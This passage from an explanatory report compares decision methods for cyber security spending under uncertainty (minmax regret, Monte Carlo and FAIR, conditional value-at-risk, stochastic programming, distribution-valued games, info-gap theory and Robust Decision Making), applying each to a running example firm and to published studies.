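A much simpler method is to set every parameter to the middle of its range and find the best plan for that one scenario. For the example firm, the mid-points are a chance of 0.175, a loss of $3.25 million, and remaining fractions of 0.475 for the sign-in package and 0.50 for the backups. Doing nothing then costs about $569,000, the sign-in package $350,000 and the backups $434,000. The sign-in package costs the least, so it is the best plan under this method, as it was under minmax regret.

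In some problems the shortcut's largest regret is guaranteed to be at most twice the lowest achievable. This holds for difference regret when the cost of a plan is a sum of separate items, each varying independently within its range. The difference in cost between two plans then has a range centred on its value at the mid-points. If M is the plan that is cheapest at the mid-points and Y is any rival, the most that M can cost above Y is no greater than the most that Y can cost above M, which is no greater than Y's largest regret.

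Let Y be the minmax regret plan and Z any third plan. M can exceed Z by at most the amount that M exceeds Y plus the amount that Y exceeds Z. Neither amount is more than Y's largest regret, so M's largest regret is at most twice Y's. Chassein and Goerigk (2014), in *A New Bound for the Midpoint Solution in Minmax Regret Optimization*, observe that it is exactly twice Y's in some contrived cases, but the mid-point plan usually does considerably better and is often the minmax regret plan itself.

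Cyber security costs do not meet the conditions, because expected loss is likelihood multiplied by loss. Suppose the example firm's only option besides doing nothing were a service that prevented all ransomware losses for $580,000 a year. At the mid-points, doing nothing costs $569,000, so the shortcut leads the firm to do nothing. But doing nothing could cost up to $1.22 million more than the service, while the service could cost at most $555,000 more than doing nothing. The shortcut's largest regret is therefore 2.2 times the lowest achievable.

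Zhang and Malacaria note that the factor of two may not hold on attack graphs either. In their database example with new mid-points of 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50, and money for three controls, the shortcut selects only c1 and c3. Adding c2 would not lower the mid-point risk, because the direct route keeps it at 0.65. With 30% uncertainty, however, c1 and c3 leave a risk of 0.78 in one scenario, and adding c2 would have reduced it to 0.455. This is partly due to how the method breaks ties, since both plans have the same risk at the mid-points. A firm with money left over could buy the extra control.

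The guarantee also weakens for a written list of scenarios, where the equivalent shortcut is to average each item's cost over the list. With K scenarios, the guaranteed factor is K instead of two, according to *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (2016). If the firm makes some choices now and the rest after it learns more, the shortcut has no general guarantee, according to *Combinatorial two-stage minmax regret problems under interval uncertainty* (2020). The shortcut gives a useful first candidate, but the firm should still calculate that plan's regrets.

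### Encryption against an attacker of unknown strength

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, April 2026) presents a model in which the worst-case and regret rules can be compared directly. An organisation protects its data with a random mix of eight cryptographic algorithms. The attacker sees which algorithm protects a target, then chooses from a list of known attacks, within a budget that the organisation does not know. The scenarios are five possible budgets, from 11 to 30 units.

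For each attacker budget, the researchers calculated the attacker's best response to every algorithm and scored the algorithm by the value it protects, less its running costs, plus a bonus for resisting quantum computers. They looked for the best mix of algorithms within limits on memory, delay and reliance on any one family of algorithms. Since no algorithm's score rises as the attacker's budget grows, the mix that does best in the worst case is the best mix for the largest budget, 30.

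| Attacker's true budget | Best possible score | Worst-case mix | Minmax regret mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70.2 | 43.9 | 66.9 |
| 15 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| 25 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |
| 30 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |

The worst-case mix has a largest regret of 26.3, compared with 3.3 for the regret mix. The regret mix does 3.3 points worse against the two strongest attackers, but 23 points better against the weakest and about 7 points better against the two in between. Which mix is better depends on how likely the strong attackers are, and neither rule uses that likelihood. An organisation that expected a hostile state to attack it would be reasonable to choose the worst-case mix.

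The mix should not be used as a recommendation. It gives 40% of the weight to SHA-256, a hash function that produces a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Hashing cannot replace encryption, because nobody can turn the fingerprint back into the file. Many of the success probabilities and protected values are also the researchers' approximations.

The model's treatment of attackers' effort is also doubtful. It measures the effort of each attack as the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations required, and then adds these logarithms. Two attacks of 2¹² and 2¹³ operations therefore use up a budget of 25, although together they need only about 2^13.6 operations. A real attacker could combine attacks with much less effort than in the model.

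All five scenarios also use the same list of published attacks, so none of them covers attacks that are still unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, but before their discovery nobody could have soundly estimated how likely an attacker was to exploit them.

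## What is gained by putting probabilities on the ranges?

The worst-case and regret rules don't account for how likely each value in a range is. If the example firm estimates these likelihoods, it can calculate the average cost of each plan and how often a year would be much worse than average.

### Monte Carlo simulation

In *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer generates thousands of possible years and works out what each plan would cost in every one. For the example firm, the computer starts each year by drawing the chance of attack, the loss and the two remaining fractions at random from probability distributions over their ranges. It then uses these values to decide at random whether an attack succeeds under each plan. The year's cost is the price of the package, plus the loss if an attack succeeds. The analyst then finds each plan's mean cost and its *tail*, which is the costliest few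 per cent of years.

Suppose the parameters are independent and every value within a range is equally likely, which is a *uniform* distribution.

| Plan | Cost at the best estimates | Mean cost with uniform distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $569,000 |
| Sign-in package | $180,000 | $350,000 |
| Backup package | $250,000 | $434,000 |

With uniform distributions on the ranges, the expected cost of doing nothing is almost three times its cost in the deterministic assessment. This is because the mean of a uniform distribution is the middle of its range, and the ranges for the chance and the loss both extend further above the best estimate than below it. The backups were the worst plan at the best estimates, but their expected cost is now $134,000 a year less than that of doing nothing.

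These means equal the totals from the mid-point shortcut, so the firm can find them without a simulation, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The means change if the quantities depend on each other. If the chance and the loss rose and fell together perfectly, doing nothing would cost $683,000 on average. If the remaining fractions moved with them too, the sign-in package would cost $486,000 and the backups $521,000, so the sign-in package would still be the cheapest plan.

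A simulation also shows how often one plan is better than another. The sign-in package has a lower expected cost than the backups in about 83% of the draws, and a lower expected cost than doing nothing in about 87%.

Random sampling adds its own error. With 10,000 trials, the estimated mean cost of doing nothing would typically be off by about $14,000, and with a million trials by about $1,400. Running more trials reduces this error but not the error from a badly chosen range.

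### The FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, breaks a cyber risk into parts that a firm can estimate separately and then simulate. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". It divides the frequency as follows:

loss events per year = threat events per year × susceptibility

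threat events per year = contacts per year × probability of action

A contact means that an attacker is in a position to act, for example because they know about a web application and can reach it. *Susceptibility* is the probability that an attempt does harm. The magnitude also has two parts. Primary losses, such as repairs, follow directly from the event. Secondary losses come from the reactions of customers, regulators and others, and only some events cause them. If primary losses average $500,000 and 80% of events also cause secondary losses averaging $1 million, the average loss per event is $1.3 million.

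The analyst does not have to estimate every part. In the running example, the staff estimated the yearly chance of a serious attack directly, without separating attempts from susceptibility. The sign-in package lowers susceptibility, and the backups lower the magnitude.

An analyst who goes deeper compares the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences, both as percentiles of the whole population of attackers. Suppose a group's capability lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles, the defences stop attackers up to somewhere between the 70th and 90th, and all values in these ranges are equally likely. The group then succeeds in 2.5% of its attempts. If its whole capability range is ten percentile points higher, it succeeds in 22.5%. The FAIR Institute describes both percentiles as abstract rather than empirical measurements, so a ninefold difference in risk can depend on a number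 that nobody can check. Estimating susceptibility directly seems safer unless the firm has good evidence about its attackers.

The *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, from The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes its own version of FAIR, explains why analysts use ranges and Monte Carlo simulation. An estimate is accurate if the true value falls inside its range, and precise if the range is narrow. For the wingspan of a Boeing 787, an estimate of exactly 107 feet is precise but wrong, while a range of 1 to 1,000 feet is accurate but too wide to be useful. The Open Group calls an estimate usefully precise when more precision would not change the decision.

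The simple open-source program pyfair calculates the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the risk from two or more FAIR factors that the user supplies. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), the analyst can give decision makers the whole distribution or one figure from it, such as the average or the chance of exceeding a certain loss. The decision can depend on which figure the analyst picks.

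### The worst few per cent of years

The table shows three measures of the tail for the example firm, again with independent uniform distributions.

| Plan | Chance that a year costs more than $3 million | Cost exceeded in 5% of years | Average cost in the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | $4.43 million | $5.21 million |
| Sign-in package | 4.7% | $2.77 million | $4.43 million |
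| Backup package | 1.3% | $2.33 million | $2.80 million |

The last column is the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. It is often more informative than the previous column, which gives only the point where the worst 5% begins. The two packages differ by $440,000 at that point, but within the worst 5% of years the sign-in package costs $1.63 million more on average. The sign-in package makes successful attacks rarer but leaves each one as expensive as before.

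The firm can choose the plan with the lowest conditional value-at-risk. Averaging over all years gives the ordinary mean, and the sign-in package is better by $84,000. Averaging over a smaller share of the worst years makes the rule more cautious, and the backups become the better choice when that share is 13% or less. The firm must choose the share itself, according to how large a loss it could survive.

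In *Risk management for cyber-infrastructure protection*, Schmidt, Albert and Zheng (2021) identify this measure as the milder rule in Zheng and Albert's work on federal supply chains. In that work, the planner maximises average protection over the worst scenarios instead of minimising average cost.

### Choosing controls that may fail

When a firm has too many possible plans to simulate each one, it can use *stochastic programming*, which gives each scenario a probability and searches for the plan with the lowest average cost:

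minimise over plans x [ sum over scenarios s of probability(s) × cost(x, s) ]

The probabilities don't always need to be precise. In the example firm's three scenarios, which its staff wrote down, the backups are the cheapest plan against specialists, and the sign-in package is the cheapest in the other two. The backups therefore have the lowest average cost only if the probability of the specialist scenario exceeds a threshold between 47% and 59%, depending on how the firm divides the remaining probability between the other two scenarios.

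In Zheng, Albert and colleagues' *A budgeted maximum multiple coverage model for cybersecurity planning and management* (2019), the uncertainty is about whether controls work at all. The model represents an attack as a set of weaknesses that the attacker needs, and each control protects some of them. Each additional weakness protected in the same attack earns fewer points. For an attack with five weaknesses, protecting the first earns 9 points, and the next four earn 7, 5, 3 and 1.

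Zheng and colleagues had too little real data, so they worked with Sandia National Laboratories to build artificial test cases. They compared a deterministic plan, which assumes that every control works, with a stochastic plan, which gives each control a 50% chance of working on each weakness and averages over 1,000 random scenarios. Three of the cases had 20 controls and 20 weaknesses, with half the weaknesses ten times as important as the rest.

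| Budget, as a share of the cost of all controls | Controls per important weakness, deterministic plan | Controls per important weakness, stochastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80–0.85 | 1.60–1.70 |
| 50% | 1.35–1.60 | 2.60–3.10 |
| 80% | 2.30–2.80 | 2.70–3.20 |

The stochastic plan included second and third controls for the most important weaknesses. If each control has a 50% chance of working, the first control on an important weakness worth 10 points adds 5 on average, and the second adds another 2.5. The first control on an unimportant weakness worth 1 point adds only 0.5. In the deterministic model the first control always works, so a second one on the same weakness adds nothing.

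When Zheng and colleagues allowed for control failures in scoring the deterministic plans, a larger budget sometimes gave a worse result. But the stochastic plans benefit from the assumption that controls fail independently. If one attack method defeats both layers, the second layer adds no protection against it. The 50% figure is also an assumption. The test cases show how the two models differ rather than how much a real organisation would gain.

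Large problems are manageable with a simple method that adds one control at a time. For 200 controls and 5,000 scenarios, this method finished in under 20 minutes, and its plan was within 1% of the best. A standard solver given the whole problem at once found no usable plan within an hour.

Uncertainty does not always change the best plan. Schmidt and colleagues studied two goals, making attacks harder overall and pushing as many attacks as possible past a set difficulty threshold. The goals can conflict. In one example, a control that adds 0.2 to the difficulty of one attack takes it past the threshold, while a control that adds 0.9 to another attack does not. They found that the stochastic model was valuable when the organisation wanted to get a relatively high number of attacks past the threshold. Otherwise, the deterministic plan was nearly optimal. This is probably because one failed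 control only slightly lowers the overall difficulty but can leave an attack just short of the threshold.

### Games with distributions as payoffs

Stochastic programming reduces each plan to an average. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (Fielder, König and colleagues, 2017) argues that averaging discards information that is already scarce. Its two-stage method keeps the whole distribution of losses for as long as possible.

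In the first stage, they set up a game for each control. The defender chooses how strictly to apply the control, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the attacker chooses a target. The loss is

loss = impact × probability of occurrence × (1 − effectiveness)

where the last factor is the remaining fraction. The effectiveness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on its most likely value. Because a control cannot be less than 0% or more than 100% effective, they *truncate* the curve by cutting off its ends. Truncation can shift the mean. If the most likely effectiveness is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean falls to about 0.87. The average remaining fraction then rises from 0.10 to 0.13, so the expected loss is nearly 30% higher.

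Each combination of a level and a target therefore has a distribution of losses instead of a single payoff. Fielder and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. To find the equilibrium, the researchers adapt *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's choices so far.

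The second stage is a *knapsack problem*, named after the task of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The firm picks one solution for each control, or leaves that control out, and keeps the total price within its budget. Fielder and colleagues judge each combination by its worst-protected target and choose the best, taking the cheapest if there is a tie. Their formula adds up the effectiveness of the chosen controls, so it makes sense only if the effectiveness figures are scaled to total no more than 1. In their tests, uncertainty often changed the recommended controls but had little effect on the expected damage.

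### How to rank distributions of losses

To solve such a game, the players must be able to tell which of two loss distributions is worse. *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2016) proposed ranking them by their *moments*. The k-th moment of a loss is the mean of its k-th power, so the first moment is the mean. The defender prefers the distribution whose moments are all smaller from some k onwards. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, 2021) calls this ranking the *tail order*.

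High powers give the largest losses so much weight that they determine the comparison. Suppose one plan certainly loses $5 million, while another has a 1% chance of losing $6 million and otherwise loses $1 million. The second plan's mean loss is only $1.05 million, but its moments are larger from the 26th onwards, so the defender should prefer the certain loss of $5 million. *Distribution-Valued Games* (Bürgin, 2020) describes such preferences as maximally risk-averse, because an arbitrarily small extra probability of a higher loss determines which plan is preferred.

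In the running example, the tail order ranks the backups first. If the firm includes the price of a package in each year's cost, doing nothing comes second and the sign-in package last. The sign-in package more than halves the average chance of a successful attack, but the worst possible year costs $6.08 million with it and $6 million without it. Fielder and colleagues avoid this result by counting prices against the budget and leaving them out of the losses.

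A related problem remains in their game. Suppose the largest possible loss is 100 units at one target and 90 at another, and a control is about 90% effective at the first and 20% at the second. The average loss is then about 13 units at the first target and 70 at the second, so an attacker who wanted a high average loss would choose the second. Under the tail order, the attacker instead chooses the well-protected first target, because a truncated bell curve leaves a tiny probability that the control does almost nothing and the loss there exceeds 90. A computer might round that probability to zero, and the answer would then depend on the rounding.

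Bürgin and colleagues also found mathematical errors in the theory. Rass and colleagues had claimed that the tail order could compare any two loss distributions in a broad class. Bürgin and colleagues constructed pairs of smooth, single-peaked distributions whose moments keep overtaking each other, so neither distribution ranks above the other. These pairs are contrived, and the ranking does work for finite lists of outcomes and for curves made of finitely many well-behaved pieces, such as truncated bell curves.

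The other error matters more for choosing controls. Bürgin and colleagues described a game in which each player has two choices and every loss is 1, 2 or 3, yet no Nash equilibrium exists under the tail order. Each cell gives the probabilities of these three losses.

| | Defender plays b1 | Defender plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays a1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Attacker plays a2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

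The players first compare the probabilities of a loss of 3. If only those mattered, the only equilibrium would be for both players to choose each option half the time, which gives a 0.3 chance of a loss of 3. When the defender does this, the attacker has the same 0.3 chance with either option, so the probability of a loss of 2 decides between them. That probability is 0.25 with a1 and 0.20 with the even mix, so the attacker switches to a1. The even mix was the only possible equilibrium, so the game has none. According to Bürgin's thesis, almost all games of this kind with finitely many possible losses have no equilibrium unless they have one in which neither player mixes options.

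In *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (2022), Rass, König and Schauer accept both counterexamples. They now require loss curves made of finitely many polynomial pieces, which can approximate any continuous curve on a bounded range as closely as needed. To replace the missing equilibrium, they propose a *lexicographic* equilibrium. The players first find the equilibria for the probability of the largest loss, then use the probability of the next largest loss only to choose among them. They argue that in the game above, an attacker who switched to a1 would gain only until the defender noticed and switched to b2, which would cut the probability of a loss of 3 to 0.1.

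They also showed that fictitious play can get stuck. In a game with average losses of 2, 5, 3 and 1 and a small spread around each, the ordinary equilibrium mixes the options and has a value of 2.6, but the adapted procedure kept choosing the same option for one player. They recommend solving a series of linear programmes instead. In September 2025, a *Correction* by Rass, König and Schauer (2025) added the condition that the 2016 ranking requires the two loss curves to have different heights at the top of their shared range.

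The criticism means that the first stage of Fielder and colleagues' method is not guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium. The resulting plans may still be good, and a firm can check by estimating the cost of any plan by simulation. The tail order's extreme caution is a stronger reason for most firms to avoid it. Conditional value-at-risk also gives priority to large losses, but the firm can choose how much.

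### Probabilities that nobody has

All these methods need probability distributions, and the example firm's staff gave only ranges and best estimates. A uniform distribution puts a 73% probability on a loss above $2 million, the figure the staff find most plausible, so it is not a neutral way to express their ignorance. It also assumes that ranges of equal width are equally likely. If the staff think instead that ranges with the same ratio between top and bottom are equally likely, so that a loss between $1 million and $2 million is as probable as one between $2 million and $4 million, they should use a *log-uniform* distribution.

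The next table shows the mean costs under four choices. The triangular and PERT distributions both peak at the best estimate, but PERT gives less weight to the extremes. The PERT mean is (lowest + 4 × best estimate + highest) / 6.

| Distribution | Nothing | Sign-in package | Backup package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $569,000 | $350,000 | $434,000 |
| Triangular | $425,000 | $285,000 | $363,000 |
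| PERT | $302,000 | $229,000 | $301,000 |
| Log-uniform for chance and loss, uniform for the rest | $309,000 | $227,000 | $304,000 |

All four fit the same ranges, but the highest estimate for doing nothing is almost twice the lowest. The FAIR Institute's model requires no particular distribution, so it does not settle which of the four to use. The institute calls the belief that FAIR requires PERT a misperception.

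A single simulation can also hide how little the firm knows. The 9.5% chance of a year costing more than $3 million with no package combines random variation with the firm's lack of knowledge. It would be 2.7% if the true chance of attack were 0.05 and 16.4% if it were 0.30.

One reply is sensitivity analysis, and the table of four distributions is a simple example. The sign-in package is the cheapest plan in every row, so the firm needs to work out which distribution is right only if it is also deciding how much money to set aside.

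The analyst should test how the uncertain inputs affect the choice between packages as well as the expected cost. With uniform distributions, uncertainty about the loss accounts for about 39% of the variance in the sign-in package's expected cost, the chance of attack for 28% and the remaining fraction for 18%, with the rest due to their combined effects. But the choice between the two packages again depends mostly on the sign-in package's remaining fraction. The backups would be cheaper on average only if that fraction's mean were above 0.62, and it is 0.475.

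A more thorough approach is to use *imprecise probabilities*, working with every distribution that fits what the firm knows. A *probability box* does this for one parameter by giving a lower and an upper limit on the probability that it falls below each value. The results are then ranges too. Kutej and Rass regard these methods as important where knowledge is very poor, but left them out of their main comparison because it covers the methods common in everyday risk management. Using game theory does not remove the imprecision either. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, points out that beliefs about a game's outcome may be imprecise because the players' payoffs are not fully known or because the game has several equilibria.

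Suppose the example firm's staff will say only that each parameter is as likely to be above its best estimate as below it. The average loss from an attack is then between $1.25 million (half the probability at $500,000 and half at $2 million) and $4 million (half at $2 million and half at $6 million). By the same reasoning, the average chance of attack is between 0.075 and 0.20. If the parameters are independent, the expected loss with no package is between about $94,000 and $800,000.

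With ranges alone, the sign-in package could be anywhere from $790,000 a year cheaper than the backups to $560,000 more expensive. The one extra judgement narrows that to between $230,000 cheaper and $70,000 more expensive, without needing a curve. Compared with doing nothing, the package could save up to $440,000 or waste up to $45,000. These ranges still don't rank the plans, but the sign-in package is the best choice under minmax regret. Its largest average regret is $70,000, compared with $230,000 or more for the backups and $440,000 or more for doing nothing.

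## What can be done when the ranges themselves are in doubt?

Every calculation so far depends on the ends of the staff's ranges being right. If the chance of an attack could exceed 0.30, the worst costs, largest regrets and simulated tails are all too low. Few ranges drawn up in the spring of 2026 can have allowed for the rise in attacks that autumn. *Deep uncertainty* is a state in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the ranges. Two methods are meant to help in that state. Info-gap theory starts from the best estimates and measures how wrong they can be before a plan becomes unacceptable. Robust Decision Making tests plans in thousands of possible futures to find the conditions under which they fail.

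### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed *info-gap theory*. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. In *Info-Gap Economics* (2008), he explains that an analysis needs a formula for the outcome, a worst acceptable result, and a family of uncertainty sets, U(h), where the number h is the *horizon of uncertainty*. At h = 0 the set contains only the best estimates. As h increases, the sets grow, and each contains all the smaller ones. They usually grow without limit, so the analyst never has to name a worst case.

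For a firm that wants its total cost to stay at or below a limit C, the *robustness function* is

ĥ(x, C) = the largest h for which [ maximum over u in U(h) of cost(x, u) ] ≤ C

As in robust optimisation, x is the plan and u is a combination of parameter values. For each plan, the analyst raises h, which widens the set of combinations considered, until the costliest combination in the set reaches the cost limit. That value of h is ĥ, and the plan with the largest ĥ is the most robust at that limit.

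For the example firm, let h be the fraction of the distance from each best estimate to the unfavourable end of its range. At h = 0.5, the chance of attack is 0.20, the loss is $4 million, and the remaining fractions are 0.625 for the sign-in package and 0.55 for the backups. The sign-in package then costs $580,000 a year and the backups $590,000. Repeating this for other values of h gives the robustness of each plan.

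| Limit on total cost a year | Nothing | Sign-in package | Backup package |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| $630,000 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| $900,000 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| $1.5 million | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.16 |

The sign-in package is the most robust plan if the limit is below about $630,000, and the backups are the most robust above that. The sign-in package starts $70,000 cheaper, but its cost rises faster because its effectiveness could fall further short of the estimate. In the last row, both packages stay within the limit even somewhat beyond the ends of the staff's ranges.

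The firm therefore has to decide how high a total it could bear. This total is still an average, so a year with an attack could cost far more. If the firm has no natural limit, the method produces a set of curves but doesn't determine how much to spend.

Ben-Haim also proposes an *opportuneness function*, the smallest h at which an unusually good result becomes possible. Here h measures movement towards the favourable ends of the ranges. Suppose the firm would consider a total of $120,000 unusually good. Doing nothing could achieve this at h = 0.36, and the sign-in package could at h = 0.42. The backups could not achieve it at any h, because they cost $150,000 to buy. Most firms will care more about robustness, but the calculation shows what they give up by buying protection they turn out not to need.

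A plan has no robustness if the firm insists on the result that its best estimates predict. The sign-in package costs $180,000 at the best estimates, so any unfavourable error in them takes it over a $180,000 limit. Ben-Haim uses this to argue against choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome, but it is true of every plan held to its own predicted cost. In the running example, the plan with the best predicted outcome is also the most robust at any limit up to $630,000.

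### How the estimates and the scale affect the answer

The best estimates influence the choice, even though the method does not require them to be right. If the staff's best estimate of the sign-in package's remaining fraction were 0.60 instead of 0.50, and the range stayed the same, the curves would cross at about $470,000. A firm with a limit of $500,000 would then choose the backups instead of the sign-in package.

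The scale for h matters even more. In the table, an error halfway to the end of one range counts as comparable to an error halfway to the end of another. The firm could instead assume that every estimate is too low by the same percentage. Both packages would then leave the same expected loss at every h, and the sign-in package would always be $70,000 cheaper. The curves would never cross, so the firm would no longer have a reason to prefer the backups at a $900,000 limit.

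This is awkward for a firm that doubts its ranges. The firm still needs them to work out how large an error of 0.1 is in each parameter, even though it no longer trusts them as limits on the errors. The relative widths of the ranges may be more believable than their end points, but that would need an argument.

### Sniedovich's objections and Ben-Haim's replies

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is the most persistent critic of info-gap theory. He mainly objects that the method examines only values near a poor estimate and that it is a form of the worst-case rule (*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich, 2007).

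The first objection is that the calculation stops at the first failure. Sniedovich proves that the answer stays the same however far the possibilities extend beyond that point. The sign-in package stays within a $300,000 limit until the chance reaches 0.14, the loss $2.8 million and the remaining fraction 0.55. If the scale for h is fixed, this result is the same whether the largest possible loss is $6 million or $60 million.

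Sniedovich shows how info-gap results depend on the estimate, using an investor who divides money between two assets and wants a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is to put half in each, and the measured robustness nearly doubles. Sniedovich asks why an investor facing severe uncertainty should prefer the first pair of estimates to the second. On this argument, info-gap theory cannot both rely on an estimate and apply to severe uncertainty, because if the estimate is good enough to build on, the uncertainty was not severe.

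In a set of answers to common questions, Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets keep expanding and are usually unbounded. He concedes that the best guess affects the decision, but says the analysis measures how wrong that guess can be without assuming it is right. This answers the charge that the analysis is designed to examine only small errors, but not Sniedovich's theorem, because what happens beyond the first failure still has no effect on the result.

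A plan can therefore be the most robust near the best estimates but do worse than another over the whole range. With a limit of $700,000, the backups have a robustness of 0.61 and the sign-in package 0.59. But if every value in the staff's ranges is equally likely, the sign-in package keeps the expected total within the limit in 92% of cases and the backups in only 88%. The robustness function does not take into account that the sign-in package might work far better than expected.

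Ben-Haim (2011) accepts that a more robust plan is not always more likely to succeed. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* gives conditions under which it is, in results called *proxy theorems*. In the simplest case, only one parameter is uncertain, and raising it moves every plan's cost in the same direction. Suppose the example firm were unsure only about the chance of attack. With a limit of $300,000, the sign-in package would be acceptable for any chance up to 0.22 and the backups for any chance up to 0.15. Any chance of attack that keeps the backups within the limit also keeps the sign-in package within it. The sign-in package, the more robust plan, is therefore at least as likely to be acceptable, whatever the true probabilities.

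The theorems need further conditions when several parameters are uncertain. One version requires the scale of the sets to match how much the outcome under each plan actually varies. A firm that cannot justify its scale cannot rely on this version, and the $700,000 case shows that the problem can arise with only a few parameters.

Sniedovich supports the second objection, that info-gap theory is a form of the worst-case rule, by rewriting the theory as a game. The decision maker chooses a plan and a value of h, and nature then picks the worst values in U(h). The score is h if the plan meets its limit everywhere in U(h), and zero otherwise. The decision maker looks for the highest guaranteed score, and the plan that achieves it is the one with the greatest robustness.

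Ben-Haim agrees that a suitably chosen worst-case model can always describe the choice, but notes that the two rules can lead the same person to different plans. For the example firm, the worst-case rule over the full ranges selects the backups, while info-gap theory with a $300,000 limit selects the sign-in package. The worst-case rule also requires an estimate of the largest possible error, which is often the least reliable part of anyone's knowledge, whereas info-gap theory requires a limit that the firm may know quite well.

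Both are right about the mathematics. Sniedovich's proof undermines the claim in Ben-Haim's books that the theory is "radically different" from all others, but a rule can be useful without being a new kind of rule. The objection about locality matters more to a manager, because it means that h is best read as a safety margin around the current estimates. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, identifies h with an older engineering measure, the *radius of stability*, which shows how far a system can move from its normal state before it might break down. He considers that measure suitable for small disturbances but not for deep uncertainty.

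### A defence budget

In the closest worked application to a security budget, *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2007) model a government that divides its national defence spending between two kinds of force. Large traditional forces protect against the most severe losses. Smaller high-technology forces that rely on precision weapons and intelligence can keep average losses down but are more likely to fail catastrophically.

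The government has best estimates of the chance of attack over a decade and of the probability of each level of damage, and both depend on how much it spends. A robustness of 100% means that the plan must give an acceptable result even if any of these probabilities is wrong by up to 100% of its estimated value. For each level of robustness, Ben-Gad and colleagues find the spending that guarantees the highest expected welfare. This table assumes that an attack could destroy at most half of the country's yearly output (GDP).

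| Robustness required | Traditional forces, % of GDP | High-technology forces, % of GDP | Total, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4.7 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 200% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| 300% | 18.8 | 7.5 | 26.3 |

A government that trusts its estimates spends little and buys only high-technology forces. As it demands more robustness, it spends more and shifts towards the forces that prevent the worst losses. The running example is similar. If the firm fixes h and looks for the lowest cost it can guarantee, it chooses the sign-in package when h is below 0.54 and the backups, which limit the damage from an attack, when h is larger.

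Ben-Gad and colleagues put the cost of moving from zero to 100% robustness at 19% of GDP. This seems too high, because it compares welfare under the best estimates with welfare under much more pessimistic ones. Their formulas imply that, if the best estimates are right, the larger budget reduces welfare by only about 4% of GDP.

The inputs are hypothetical, so the percentages are no guide to what a country or firm should spend. They also depend heavily on the largest possible loss. If an attack could destroy all of GDP instead of half, the recommended budget rises from 1.5% to 7.4% at zero robustness and from 9.8% to 28.8% at 100%. Ben-Gad and colleagues' method allows for errors in the probabilities but treats this maximum as known. A firm unsure of the maximum would have to include that doubt in its uncertainty sets.

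### Robust Decision Making

*Robust Decision Making*, or RDM, uses models to test plans, while accepting that the models may predict badly. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) says the method uses computation "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". RDM comes from RAND, an American research organisation whose staff argued in the early 1980s over the value of combat simulations. When British ships set out for the Falkland Islands in 1982, the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight.

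RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. The participants first agree on their goals, the plans they might adopt, the uncertainties, and a model that connects them. A computer then runs each plan through many futures. Next, statistical software searches the results for simple conditions that distinguish the futures in which a plan fails, a step called *scenario discovery*. The participants use these conditions to revise the plan and test it again, or weigh the trade-offs and decide whether the revision is worth adopting.

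Suppose the example firm doubts its upper limits for the chance of attack and the loss, and doubles them. The chance now runs from 0.05 to 0.60 and the loss from $500,000 to $12 million, while the ranges for the remaining fractions stay the same. The firm spreads its futures evenly over these ranges and counts a plan as failing if its expected total exceeds $900,000 a year. The sign-in package fails in about 45% of the futures and the backups in about 53%.

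About 60% of the sign-in package's failures occur in futures where the chance of attack is above 0.30 and the loss is above $6 million. The package fails in 94% of these futures. The backups fail in almost all of them too, so switching packages would not help. The firm might therefore question its assumption that it can afford only one package. If their effects multiply, buying both would reduce the failures to about 26% of futures. At the best estimates, this would cost $280,000 a year, which is $100,000 more than the sign-in package alone. The finance director can now decide whether the extra protection is worth $100,000 a year, which is a clearer question than whether the chance of attack is really 0.10.

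The revised plan could also be *adaptive*. The firm could buy the sign-in package now and add backups only if attacks become more frequent.

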